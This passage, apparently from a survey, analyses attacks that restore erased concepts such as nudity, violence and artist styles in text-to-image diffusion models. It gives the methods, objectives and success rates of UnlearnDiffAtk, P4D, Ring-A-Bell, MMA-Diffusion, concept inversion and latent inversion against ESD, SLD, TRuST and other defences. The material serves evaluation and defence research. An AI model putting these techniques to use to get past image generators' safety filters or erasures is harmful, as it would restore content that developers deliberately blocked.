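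| Attack | What it uses from the erased model | What else the attacker holds | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Weights and gradients | A target image that shows the concept | Prompt |
| P4D | Weights and gradients | The original model and a prompt that makes it show the concept | Prompt |
| Ring-A-Bell | Nothing | A text encoder and pairs of prompts with and without the concept | Prompt |
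| MMA-Diffusion | Nothing, or only the text encoder (descriptions differ) | A surrogate model | Prompt, and an input image if the system accepts one |
| Concept inversion | Weights and gradients | Pictures of the concept | Embedding |
| Latent inversion | Weights, or nothing if the original model stands in | Pictures of the concept, plus the original model in the second case | Starting latent |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Pictures of the concept with captions | Weights |

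None of the seven attacks requires the attacker to know how the developer erased the concept, so a tester can use them against any defence. An adaptive attack is designed around a particular defence, so it would need a separate row for each defence.

The "nothing" in the Ring-A-Bell row also needs a qualification, because the attack needs a text encoder to prepare its prompts. It can use CLIP's, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses, so the attacker in effect has an exact copy of one part of the target. Defences that retrain the text encoder, such as AdvUnlearn, break this match. That may explain some of AdvUnlearn's good results against Ring-A-Bell, and an attacker who had the retrained encoder might do better.

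### The original model or a target image

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both use the erased model's weights and change only the prompt, so they usually get the same label, but their other requirements differ.

P4D searches for a prompt that makes the erased model's noise prediction match the one the original model makes from an ordinary prompt for the concept, so the attacker has to run both models. Hsu and colleagues add that the two models need similar architectures, since otherwise comparing their noise predictions means little. The attack's code can limit its use further. In their certification paper, Mansi and colleagues ran P4D on SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, but not on SDXL-Turbo, because the code supports only one text encoder and SDXL-Turbo has two.

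UnlearnDiffAtk uses a target image instead of the original model. It searches for a prompt that helps the erased model predict the noise the attacker has added to that image. The attacker doesn't need an external classifier either, because the erased model's prediction error indicates how well a prompt fits the image. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, removing the original model did not weaken the attack. Against ESD on 142 nudity prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 76.1% of cases and P4D in 69.7%.

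In those tests, however, the target images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original model of the defences under attack. The attacker therefore needed the original model's output before the search, though not the model itself during it. Zhang and colleagues also tried target images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The success rate against ESD was then 73.9% for nudity, a difference of three prompts, and it stayed at 60% for churches. For Van Gogh's style it rose from 76% to 82%, with success defined as the style being among the classifier's top three guesses. They describe the success rate with pictures from the internet as competitive. The attacker seems to need a relevant picture, but its source seems to make little difference.

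### Which attackers each deployment allows

A hosted service that takes only prompts gives its users the least access. They see the generated images but can't inspect the weights, supply an embedding or switch off a safety step.

Transfer attacks, which the attacker prepares on another model and applies unchanged, suit this setting. Hsu and colleagues took prompts that Ring-A-Bell had generated for testing erased models and tried them on four services: Midjourney, DALL·E 2, Gen-2 and Stability AI's Clipdrop. A successful attack on such a service gets past the whole system, including any filters on prompts or images, so the result can't be attributed to erasure alone.

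The table has no row for a user who looks at each picture and rewords the prompt, although this is the easiest attack for an ordinary user. The attack has been automated, but Chin and colleagues say that one such search against black-box generators takes a lot of computation because it can't use the separate denoising steps. A test that uses only a fixed list of transferred prompts will miss what a patient user could find.

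Some services accept pictures or learned embeddings, which Weng and colleagues link to image editing and personalised generation. Their black-box attacker has no access to the erased model's weights but still supplies an embedding or a latent. A text box doesn't allow this, so their black-box results don't apply to a prompt-only service.

A service can also give its users the conditions that Weng and colleagues call white-box without showing them the model's weights. An editing service does this if it uses its own erased model to recover a latent from an uploaded picture, and a personalisation service does it if it trains embeddings on its erased model. For the personalisation service, the relevant Receler figure would be the 56.0% for embeddings trained on the erased model, even though its users are black-box attackers by the usual definition.

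When a model's weights are openly released, anyone can remove an inference-time defence, load a different text encoder, or try any attack in the table whose other requirements they can meet. Tests that use only prompt-based attacks understate what such an attacker can do.

For example, *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model for TRuST, a defence that retrains the cross-attention weights most closely tied to the concept. Its strongest attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the erasure procedure, which the paper says could be learned through open release, model extraction, breaches or insiders. Yet the main tests let the attacker change only the prompt, a limit that people with their own copy of the model have no reason to accept.

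Mansi and colleagues partly fill the gap with two further tests, in which the attacker runs TRuST at a different numerical precision or fine-tunes it on 349 nude images. Neither brought back much nudity. But the fine-tuning lasted only 30 steps, and an attacker who has downloaded the model can fine-tune it for longer.

### Why attack an erased model when the original is available

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is public, so anyone who wants pictures that an erased version refuses to make can run the original. This objection applies to P4D, which needs the original model, a requirement that Hsu and colleagues list among the practical limits of such attacks. It also applies to latent inversion when the original model stands in for the erased one, and to any test whose target images come from the original. On this view, nobody would bother to carry out these attacks, however high their success rates.

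These tests are best defended as audits. Chin and colleagues present P4D as a debugging tool for developers, who have both the original and the erased model, and they distinguish red-teaming (a deliberate search for weaknesses) from a potential attacker's perspective. A red team should use all the information it has. The original model helps the auditor find a prompt, but the erased model still has to generate the picture. Once the auditor finds a prompt that works, anyone else could use it without the original model.

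An audit that finds prompts eliciting the erased concept supports the conclusion that the model can still produce it from text. This refutes the claim that the concept was removed, and also the claim that nobody can get around the defence even with access to the weights. Researchers can also use audit results to rank defences if they ran the same search against each one.

An auditor's attack results don't measure how often users of a hosted service would succeed, because those users would have to find the prompts without the auditor's advantages. The results also don't show that publishing the erased model gives anyone a new ability, because that depends on whether the original model is already public.

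If a company trains its own generator, erases a concept and publishes only the erased weights, outsiders can't run P4D as designed, but they can use UnlearnDiffAtk with any suitable picture, learn an embedding or fine-tune the model. The objection no longer applies to these attacks, because nobody outside the company has the original model. The company can still use P4D for internal audits. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 matter mostly as evidence about erasure methods that a developer might later use in such a release.

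An audit with full access may miss attacks that weaker attackers can find. Chin and colleagues found that, for some defences, switching the safety mechanism off during the search made it easier to find prompts that still worked after they switched it back on. The defence had interfered with the search more than with the finished prompts. An audit should therefore include transfer attacks even when the auditor has the weights.

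### Labels that change from one passage to the next

Published labels can't reliably replace the three answers, as MMA-Diffusion shows most clearly. In its review of earlier work, the September 2026 certification paper by Mansi and colleagues describes MMA-Diffusion as a static, black-box attack that relies on a surrogate and never queries the target. In describing its own experiments, the same paper calls it an adaptive attack that optimises prompt tokens directly against the target's text encoder, and groups it with P4D as having gradient access to the deployed model. The TRuST paper, also by Mansi and colleagues, counts it as static, and Kim and Qi place it among the attacks that need no access to the denoising network.

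Both descriptions in the certification paper could refer to the same computation. ESD and UCE leave the text encoder unchanged, so the target's encoder is identical to the public copy. An attacker who uses the encoder's gradients has access to part of the target but learns nothing about the erasure.

Whether MMA-Diffusion is labelled adaptive or static affects the paper's conclusion that adaptive attacks generally find more failures than the static Ring-A-Bell. Mansi and colleagues report average success rates for 36 combinations of generator, erasure method and type of concept. MMA-Diffusion scored higher than Ring-A-Bell in 25 of them. P4D, which certainly uses the erased weights, scored higher in only 10 of the 18 combinations where they could run it. Counting MMA-Diffusion as static would therefore remove most of the evidence that adaptive attacks do better.

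The term "adaptive" can also mislead, because both papers apply it to attacks that use the target's weights. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk use these weights but pursue the same objective against every defence. Mansi and colleagues report success rates against TRuST of 0.27% for P4D and 1.18% for UnlearnDiffAtk. These figures are evidence that TRuST resists two standard white-box attacks, but they don't measure its resistance to an attack designed around how it selects the weights to retrain.

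The TRuST paper also lists I2P as a static attack. Mansi and colleagues describe it as using a large language model to paraphrase and obscure the target concept. This doesn't match the original I2P paper by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, whose prompts came from real users, not from an attack on any defence.

The I2P column in the TRuST comparison therefore measures suppression on ordinary prompts, so the static tests contain two attacks, not three. Some defences fail much more often under these attacks than on I2P. ESD's failure rate is 14.0% on I2P, compared with 17.9% for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it rises to 52.8% under Ring-A-Bell and 87.3% under MMA-Diffusion.

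## Attacks through the text prompt

Most published robustness figures come from a few standard attacks that change only the prompt, chiefly UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion. The original results date from 2023 and 2024, and most concern Stable Diffusion 1.4 and early defences such as ESD and SLD. They explain why these attacks became standard but are a poor guide to how well newer defences resist them.

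### UnlearnDiffAtk

UnlearnDiffAtk builds on the diffusion classifier, a way of using an image generator to label pictures. Take a picture $x$ and a list of possible prompts $c_1, c_2, \dots$ If all the prompts are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $c_i$ is the right label:

$$p_\theta(c_i\mid x)=\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c_i)}{\sum_j p_\theta(x\mid c_j)} .$$

A diffusion model doesn't provide $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ directly, but its denoising error for the picture and the prompt, averaged over many steps and noise samples, is a usable substitute:

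$$d(c)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The network's error is lower when the prompt fits the picture. Replacing $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ with $e^{-d(c)}$ turns the generator into a classifier.

The attacker takes a target image that shows the erased concept and looks for the prompt $c'$ that the erased model would rate as its best label. Rearranging the formula gives

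$$p_\theta(c'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{d(c')}\sum_j e^{-d(c_j)}} ,$$

where the sum runs over the competing prompts. That sum doesn't depend on $c'$, so the probability is highest when $d(c')$ is lowest, whatever the competitors are. The attack therefore reduces to

$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\rVert_2^2 .$$

Zhang and colleagues derive the same objective using an upper bound, but the bound isn't needed when the list of competitors is fixed. The objective is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model. Like training, the attack keeps the picture fixed, but it adjusts the prompt instead of the weights.

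A low error does not show that an attack has succeeded, because a prompt can lower the error by describing the colours or background of the target image and leaving out the concept. The tester still has to generate an image from the finished prompt and run the detector on it.

The search also has to produce real tokens, so that the attack is text anyone could type into the model. A gradient step can move an embedding by any small amount, but only a limited set of embeddings corresponds to tokens. UnlearnDiffAtk therefore uses projected gradient descent. In each of 40 iterations, it moves the embeddings of the added tokens in the direction that lowers the error, then maps them back to real tokens.

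The attack puts a few tokens in front of the original prompt, which it leaves unchanged. It uses five tokens for nudity, violence and illegal activity, and three for styles and objects, whose prompts are usually shorter. The limit is meant to keep the change to the prompt small, and it does not seem to weaken the attack much. Against ESD on nudity, the success rate ranged from 71.1% to 76.1% across seven lengths and was highest with five tokens. Position mattered more than length. Placing the tokens after the prompt lowered the success rate to 66.9%.

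The table shows the original results for ESD, SLD at its maximum setting, and Forget-Me-Not (FMN), an early fine-tuning method. The first figure in each cell is the success rate of the unaltered prompts and the second is the rate under attack. For Van Gogh, an image counted as a success only if the classifier's top prediction was his style.

| Target concept | Prompts | ESD | FMN | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
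| Nudity | 142 | 20.4% → 76.1% | 88.0% → 97.9% | 33.1% → 82.4% |
| Violence | 756 | 27.1% → 80.8% | 43.4% → 84.1% | 22.9% → 62.6% |
| Illegal activity | 727 | 31.0% → 85.0% | 32.8% → 86.7% | 27.8% → 82.8% |
| Van Gogh's style | 50 | 2% → 32% | 10% → 56% | not tested |
| Church | 50 | 14% → 60% | 52% → 96% | not tested |
| Parachute | 50 | 4% → 54% | 46% → 100% | not tested |
| Tench (a fish) | 50 | 2% → 36% | 42% → 100% | not tested |
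| Garbage truck | 50 | 2% → 24% | 40% → 98% | not tested |

The second figure includes the prompts that needed no attack. With ESD, 29 of the 142 nudity prompts worked unaltered, and the attack succeeded on 79 of the other 113, or 70%. FMN's 97.9% for nudity is much weaker evidence of the attack's strength, because FMN had suppressed so little before the attack. The search took 26 to 39 minutes per prompt.

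Zhang and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the optimised tokens with random ones and allowed 40 tries, the same number as the attack's iterations. Random text succeeded on 57.7% of the nudity prompts against ESD. The optimised attack added 79 successes to those from the plain prompts, and random text would account for about 53 of them. Optimisation helps, but ESD's weakness in this test was not confined to rare, carefully chosen strings, since putting random tokens in front of the prompt and retrying achieves two-thirds of the gain.

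The reported rate for random seeds is 14.0%, but this is the average share of seeds that worked for each prompt. It can't be compared with the 57.7%, which appears to count a prompt as broken if any of the 40 tries worked.

Against TRuST, a 2026 defence, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in only 1.18% of cases.

### P4D

P4D asks the erased model to imitate the original one. The attacker gives the original model a prompt $c$ that produces the concept, takes the resulting picture, adds noise to its latent and records the original model's noise prediction. The search then looks for a prompt $c'$ that makes the erased model predict the same thing:

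$$\min_{c'}\ \lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\rVert_2^2 .$$

If the two models make the same prediction from the same noisy latent, they remove the same noise and should arrive at similar pictures.

This objective has the same second term as UnlearnDiffAtk's, the erased model's prediction given the prompt being searched for. The two objectives differ in what that prediction has to match and in what the attacker must run.

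| | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D |
|---|---|---|
| Value to match | The noise $\epsilon$ that the attacker added | The original model's prediction $\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)$ |
| Source of the latent $z_t$ | Any picture that shows the concept | A picture that the original model made from $c$ |
| Networks run during the search | The erased model | The erased model and the original |
| Tokens under search | Three to five, in front of the prompt | 16 new ones, or one after every three tokens of the prompt |

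The two values to match are closer than they look, because the original model's prediction is itself an estimate of the added noise. Suppose the attacker averaged over many pictures of the concept and the original model's estimate were as good as possible, meaning that it equalled the average noise given $z_t$ and $c$. The errors would then split into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\rVert_2^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\rVert_2^2 .$$

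The left side is UnlearnDiffAtk's objective and the last term is P4D's. The term between them doesn't contain $c'$, so the same prompt would be optimal for both attacks. With a single target image, the optimal prompts can differ, because UnlearnDiffAtk's objective then also depends on how well the prompt fits the details of that image. Still, the calculation helps to explain why dropping the original model weakened UnlearnDiffAtk so little.

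Chin and colleagues generated three images per prompt and tested P4D only on prompts for which the original model showed the concept at least once and the defended model never did, so the success rate without an attack is zero by construction. They counted a prompt as broken if any of three new images showed the concept. The table gives their results for nudity. The "either" column counts prompts that at least one of the two versions of P4D broke. The last column is a control that inserts random tokens without any search.

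| Defence | Prompts | 16 new tokens | Inserted tokens | Either | Random inserted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 361 | 50.7% | 47.2% | 66.6% | 14.1% |
| SLD, maximum setting | 204 | 25.7% | 38.7% | 52.7% | 22.9% |
| SLD, strong setting | 112 | 34.0% | 37.8% | 55.3% | 23.1% |
| Negative prompt (Stable Diffusion 2.0) | 209 | 25.4% | 20.4% | 41.0% | 18.2% |

P4D ran 3,000 gradient steps per prompt, which took 20 to 30 minutes on two graphics cards. It generated an image every 50 steps and kept the prompt whose image most resembled the original model's. The random control did not select the best of many tries, so the gap between the last column and the others overstates the gradient's contribution.

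Two further checks strengthen the results. When people reviewed the images that the detector had flagged for ESD, they rejected 6.7% of those from P4D's 16-token version and 31% of those from 16 random tokens. Random strings tend to produce strange pictures, on which the detector is less reliable. Chin and colleagues also ran the successful prompts at ten new seeds. On average, the 16-token prompts still worked at 7.4 of the ten seeds for ESD and at 9.6 for SLD's maximum setting, so most did not depend on a particular starting latent.

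Zhang and colleagues measured a higher rate for P4D against ESD, 69.7%, but that figure includes the prompts that needed no attack. Without those prompts, P4D succeeded on 70 of 113, or 62%, compared with 70% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

Chin and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking from nearly the same comparison. One of their baselines adapts PEZ, a gradient method for finding real tokens, so that the defended model's prediction matches the noise added to a target image, which is essentially UnlearnDiffAtk's objective. Against ESD, this baseline succeeded on 26.6% of prompts, about half the rate of P4D's 16-token version, and it also did worse against the other three defences. The set-up differed from Zhang and colleagues' in the optimiser, the number and placement of tokens, and the choice of target image. In both papers, the better attack was the one its own designers had tuned. Neither comparison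 shows that one objective is better, and a success rate for "P4D" or "UnlearnDiffAtk" depends heavily on who implemented the search.

Against TRuST in 2026, P4D succeeded in only 0.27% of cases.

### Ring-A-Bell

Ring-A-Bell never touches the denoising network. It starts from the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the text encoder's output. The attacker writes $N$ pairs of prompts that say nearly the same thing, except that the first of each pair, $P_i^{+}$, contains the concept and the second, $P_i^{-}$, doesn't. Subtracting the embeddings cancels most of what the two prompts share, and averaging over the pairs removes the quirks of any single wording:

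$$\hat c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(P_i^{+})-f(P_i^{-})\bigr) .$$

Here $f$ is the text encoder. The attacker then takes an ordinary test prompt $P$, pushes its embedding along this direction with strength $\eta$, and searches for a string of $K$ real tokens whose embedding comes closest to the result:

$$\min_{\hat P\in S^K}\ \bigl\lVert f(\hat P)-\bigl(f(P)+\eta\,\hat c\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

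with $S$ as the encoder's vocabulary. Hsu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm for the search. It keeps a population of 200 candidate strings, recombines and mutates the better ones, and repeats this for 3,000 generations. This needs many runs of the text encoder but no image generation, and the finished prompts can serve against any number of models.

In the original tests, Hsu and colleagues generated one image for each of 95 nudity prompts from I2P. They ran the attack once with a single configuration and once with three, counting a prompt as broken if any of the three worked.

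| Model | Plain prompts | One configuration | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% |
| ESD | 12.6% | 35.8% | 55.8% |
| SLD, maximum setting | 2.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| SLD, medium setting | 30.5% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Negative prompt | 4.2% | 34.7% | 49.5% |
| FMN | 37.9% | 68.4% | 94.7% |

Ring-A-Bell nearly doubles the rate even for the undefended model (first row), because moving along $\hat c$ strengthens the concept in the prompt. Part of the increase for every defence comes from these stronger prompts and would occur even if the defence blocked the same proportion of them. Dividing each defence's rate by the undefended model's rate roughly separates this effect from a loss of protection. For ESD, the surviving share of nudity rises from 24% on plain prompts to 38% under attack, which is a real loss of protection but smaller than the near-tripling from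 12.6% to 35.8% suggests. For SLD's medium setting, the share rises from 58% to 98%, so that defence practically stops working.

The results for violence were different. On 250 prompts, the attack raised ESD's rate of violent images from 42.4% to 54.0% and the original model's from 60.4% to 96.4%. The ratio of ESD's rate to the original model's fell from 70% to 56%, so ESD blocked a larger proportion of the original model's violent images under attack than without it.

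The results for violence also depend on how the attacker defines the concept. The attack succeeded against ESD in 66.0% of cases with 20 pairs of prompts about blood, but in only 54.0% with 30 pairs that also covered firearms and robbery. Hsu and colleagues suggest that Q16, the classifier they used for violence, detects blood especially easily. The blood-only direction may therefore have triggered the classifier more often without being better at restoring violence in general.

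Ring-A-Bell remains a common test because it takes few resources to apply. In 2026 results, its success rate ranges from 52.8% against ESD in the TRuST comparison to zero against ACE in one test by Pham and colleagues.

### MMA-Diffusion

MMA-Diffusion also works through a text encoder, but its target is the embedding of a complete, explicit prompt instead of a direction. The attacker chooses a target prompt $p$ that names the unwanted content and searches for a string $p'$ with a similar embedding and no words that a prompt filter would reject:

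$$\max_{p'}\ \cos\bigl(f(p'),f(p)\bigr) .$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and decreases as they diverge. The search follows the gradients of a surrogate model's encoder and produces a string of 20 tokens. The resulting prompts work on other generators to the extent that those generators encode text similarly.

An optional second part of the attack, for systems that edit images, adds a small perturbation to the input image so that the edited result gets past the safety checker, the filter that examines finished images. A model that takes only text has no input image to perturb, so tests of erased text-to-image models use only the text part.

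The original tests covered Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, SLD at its medium setting, an open reimplementation of DALL·E 2 and the hosted services Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai. The aim was to get past prompt filters and safety checkers, which is a different task from undoing an erasure. A filter checks for forbidden words, so a string with the same meaning but different words gets past it. The denoising network of an erased model receives only the prompt's embedding, not its words. If the search worked perfectly, $p'$ would have the same embedding as $p$ and the erased model would respond to both in the same way, so any defence that blocked the explicit prompt would also block the disguised one.

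Against ESD, which leaves the text encoder unchanged, the attack can therefore succeed for two reasons. The explicit target prompts may already get through, so the disguise adds nothing. Alternatively, the disguised prompt may match its target imperfectly, and the difference may happen to put it outside the region that the erasure covers. Determining which explanation applies to the 87.3% against ESD in the 2026 TRuST comparison requires the rate for the target prompts themselves. ESD's rate on plain I2P prompts can't replace it, because most of those prompts are much less explicit.

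### Why a prompt attack fails

If the detector is right, a successful attack of this kind proves that some prompt can bring the concept back. An attack can fail for several reasons, and a robust defence is only one of them.

A transferred prompt may fail only because it does not fit the new model. Chin and colleagues took the prompts that P4D had found against one defence and tried them on the others. Of the prompts found against ESD, 94.9% also worked against SLD's maximum setting, but only 17.8% of those found against SLD's maximum setting worked against ESD. Testing ESD with only the SLD prompts would therefore make it look fairly robust, although P4D succeeded on about half of ESD's test prompts when it searched on ESD directly.

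Adding tokens optimised against one model can make a prompt less effective against another. When Zhang and colleagues applied the prompts they had optimised against ESD to FMN, 116 of 142 produced nudity, compared with 125 without the added tokens. The added tokens presumably weakened the effect of the rest of the prompt.

Running the prompts on the original model is a useful first check, since a prompt that doesn't produce the concept there may just be a bad prompt. The check isn't decisive, because about 19% of the prompts P4D used to break ESD did not produce nudity in the original model. Some effective prompts therefore exploit peculiarities of the erased model.

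An attack that uses the erased model's own gradients avoids the problem of fit, but its search can stall. The gradient indicates how a tiny change to an embedding would affect the loss, but the nearest real token may be far away, and switching to it may worsen the loss. The search may also get stuck on a string that no small change improves, even though a very different string would work. CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows roughly $3\times10^{23}$ five-token strings, and UnlearnDiffAtk's 40 iterations visit at most 40 of them.

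In practice, searches often stall. Chin and colleagues ran P4D against ESD with 8, 16 and 32 new tokens. The attack succeeded on 54.9%, 50.7% and 59.0% of the prompts respectively, but on 77.9% with at least one of the three lengths. Many of the prompts that the defence seemed to block at any one length were therefore cases where the search had failed.

Another of their baselines optimises the embedding freely, without projecting it to real tokens. Every string of real tokens is also a point in this larger space, so the best free embedding must do at least as well on the objective as the best string. Yet with 16 tokens, the free search succeeded on only 13.3% of ESD's prompts, compared with 50.7% for the search restricted to real tokens. Either the optimiser missed better solutions, or it found embeddings that scored well on the objective without producing the concept.

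The choice of optimiser alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. Hsu and colleagues kept Ring-A-Bell's objective but replaced its genetic algorithm with PEZ, and the success rate against ESD dropped from 35.8% to 11.6%, slightly below the 12.6% for plain prompts. A tester who tried only PEZ would have concluded that the attack adds nothing to plain prompts against ESD. Against negative prompting, PEZ did better, with a success rate of 56.8% compared with 34.7% for the genetic algorithm, so no single optimiser is a safe choice for every defence.

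Sometimes a defence obstructs the attacker's search. The success rate of P4D's 16-token version rose when SLD's safety guidance was off during the search but on for the test, from 25.7% to 41.0% at SLD's maximum setting and from 34.0% to 50.3% at its strong setting. Chin and colleagues compare this to obfuscated gradients, a known problem in research on image classifiers. A defence with this problem looks strong because it gives the attacker misleading gradients, but the harmful inputs still exist.

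How well a gradient-free search performs relative to a gradient-based one depends on the defence. Chin and colleagues compared P4D with Advprompt, a black-box method that needs no gradients, on ten prompts per defence. Against ESD, P4D succeeded on nine prompts and Advprompt on one. Against negative prompting, P4D succeeded on three and Advprompt on four. A difference of one prompt in ten is no evidence that Advprompt is better against negative prompting, but P4D's access to the weights gave it no clear advantage there.

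A low success rate is therefore more informative when the tester has varied the prompt length, the optimiser and the starting point, and has included random tokens as a control. Even then, it covers only the prompts that the searches tried, and a later attack may find others that work. It also doesn't measure attacks that bypass the text prompt. *TINA*, a 2026 paper on attacks that use no text, argues that attackers and defenders have both come to treat erasure as cutting the link between words and pictures, while the model's visual knowledge of the concept persists.

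## Attacks through embeddings, latents and weights

Attackers who run an erased model on their own computer can supply an embedding or a starting latent, or retrain the weights. These attacks often succeed where prompt attacks fail, but they let the attacker give the model much more information about the concept.

Five tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000 carry at most 78 bits of information. A single learned embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 consists of 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 16-bit precision. A starting latent has 16,384 numbers, so it can contain a picture, which five tokens can't. When one of these attacks brings a concept back, the tester therefore has to work out how much came from the model and how much from the attacker.

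### Concept inversion

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, turned textual inversion into an attack called concept inversion. The attacker collects a few pictures of the target concept, for example from an image search, and writes a prompt with a placeholder where the concept's name would go. The search then adjusts only the placeholder's embedding $v$:

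$$v^*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(v),t)\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $z_t$ is a noisy latent made from one of the pictures, and $c(v)$ is the embedding of the whole prompt, including $v$. The objective is the same as UnlearnDiffAtk's, except that $v$ doesn't have to correspond to real tokens. Pham, Marshall and colleagues ruled out changing the model's weights because they considered fine-tuning a trivial way to undo an erasure.

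When $v$ does not have to match a real token, the attack can search the whole 768-dimensional embedding space. An erasure may cover the concept's name, its synonyms and nearby embeddings, yet leave other regions that still produce the concept. The search also avoids the jumps between real tokens that can stall a prompt search.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues attacked seven defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object or celebrity, first with the name in the prompt and then with the learned embedding. Ablating Concepts trains the model to treat the target as a related, broader concept. Selective Amnesia trains it to produce substitute pictures and penalises changes to weights that matter for other concepts.

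| Defence | Ten objects | Two celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% → 60.1% | 0.4% → 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 62.3% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% → 44.6% | 0.3% → 47.0% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% → 45.5% | 1.9% → 76.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% → 40.3% | 4.8% → 67.1% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% → 76.2% | 44.7% → 73.2% |
| SLD, medium setting | 23.0% → 79.5% | 5.0% → 72.3% |
| Original model, name only | 77.9% | 90.9% |

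Their conclusion that the attack fully circumvents all seven defences is too strong. Against Forget-Me-Not, the attack brought back parachutes in 93.4% of images but chain saws in only 0.2%, and it never produced a recognisable church or English springer spaniel. The averages show only that every defence is vulnerable for some objects.

Standard textual inversion failed against negative prompting and SLD because its objective ignores guidance, which both defences alter during generation. Pham, Marshall and colleagues rewrote the objective so that the learned embedding counteracts the altered guidance. SLD's safety term depends on earlier denoising steps, so they approximated it from a subset of steps to save memory. A tester who had tried only the standard attack, and not these adaptive versions, would have judged both defences robust.

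### What the embedding may supply

Some erased models produced more of the concept under attack than the original model did when prompted with the concept's name. In one study, 50 participants rated how closely pictures matched an artist's style on a five-point scale. The erased model's average rating rose from 1.31 with the artist's name to 3.7 with the learned embedding, which was higher than the original model's rating. For nudity, NudeNet detected an average of 99.75 exposed body parts for the original model, 26.21 after erasure and 170.93 under attack.

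An embedding fitted to real examples may describe a concept better than the concept's name does. The original model could have contained more information about an artist than the name alone brings out. But the embedding could also have added information that the model lacked, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues ran two control experiments on textual inversion. In the first, they tested it on concepts that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had probably seen often in training and on concepts that were probably missing from its training data. In the second, they trained two small diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and left one digit out of the second model's training data. In both experiments, textual inversion worked significantly worse for concepts that were poorly represented in training.

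The MNIST experiment is valuable because its second model never learned the missing digit. That model did worse, but it may not have failed completely, and digits are simple shapes that share strokes. The results make it unlikely that the embedding supplies everything, but they don't show how much of the 60.1% for ESD it accounts for.

Embeddings learned on the erased model also produced the concept in the original model. Pham, Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that erasure only moves the concept to a different place in the embedding space. The result fits that explanation, but the embeddings could also work on both models because they carry much of the concept themselves.

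Better evidence comes from running the same attack on models that resist it. In tests by Lu and colleagues, textual inversion recovered the concept in 0.6% of images from a model edited by gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse at denoising pictures of the concept. The rate was 6.2% for a model edited with a task vector, a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. As with STEREO, these low rates suggest that recovery depends on the model as well as the embedding, although both models also became worse at generating unrelated concepts.

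### M-ErasureBench

Weng and colleagues designed M-ErasureBench to compare text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents under the same set-up. The attacker prepares the embeddings and latents on either the erased model or the original, which gives four scenarios, and text prompts are the fifth. The target concepts are the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image dataset: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each class has 150 test cases, made from five short prompts with 30 seeds each.

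The benchmark's score is the Concept Reproduction Rate, the share of images in which GroundingDINO finds the erased object. GroundingDINO is a detector that looks for objects named in a text description. The rate is equivalent to an attack success rate. On ordinary prompts, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 96.1%.

| Input | Prepared on | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object | – | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
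| Adversarial prompt (Ring-A-Bell) | – | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding | Erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding | Original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, noisy reference picture | Original model | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt | Erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent, prompt naming the object | Erased model | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
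| Inverted latent, empty prompt | Original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent, prompt naming the object | Original model | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

Receler's adversarial training works well against adversarial prompts, which leave its rate unchanged but more than double ESD's. The training protects only partly against embeddings fitted to Receler's own weights. The 56.0% average covers objects with very different rates, from 18.0% for birds to 92.0% for dogs.

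Weng and colleagues learned a separate embedding from each reference picture generated by the original model. An embedding fitted to one picture can store more of its details than one fitted to a varied set, because it only has to reproduce that picture. Embeddings prepared on the original model from the same pictures succeeded against ESD 41.2% of the time, compared with 91.1% for those learned on the erased model. The pictures alone therefore don't explain the high rates, and the search also has to find an embedding that suits the erased model.

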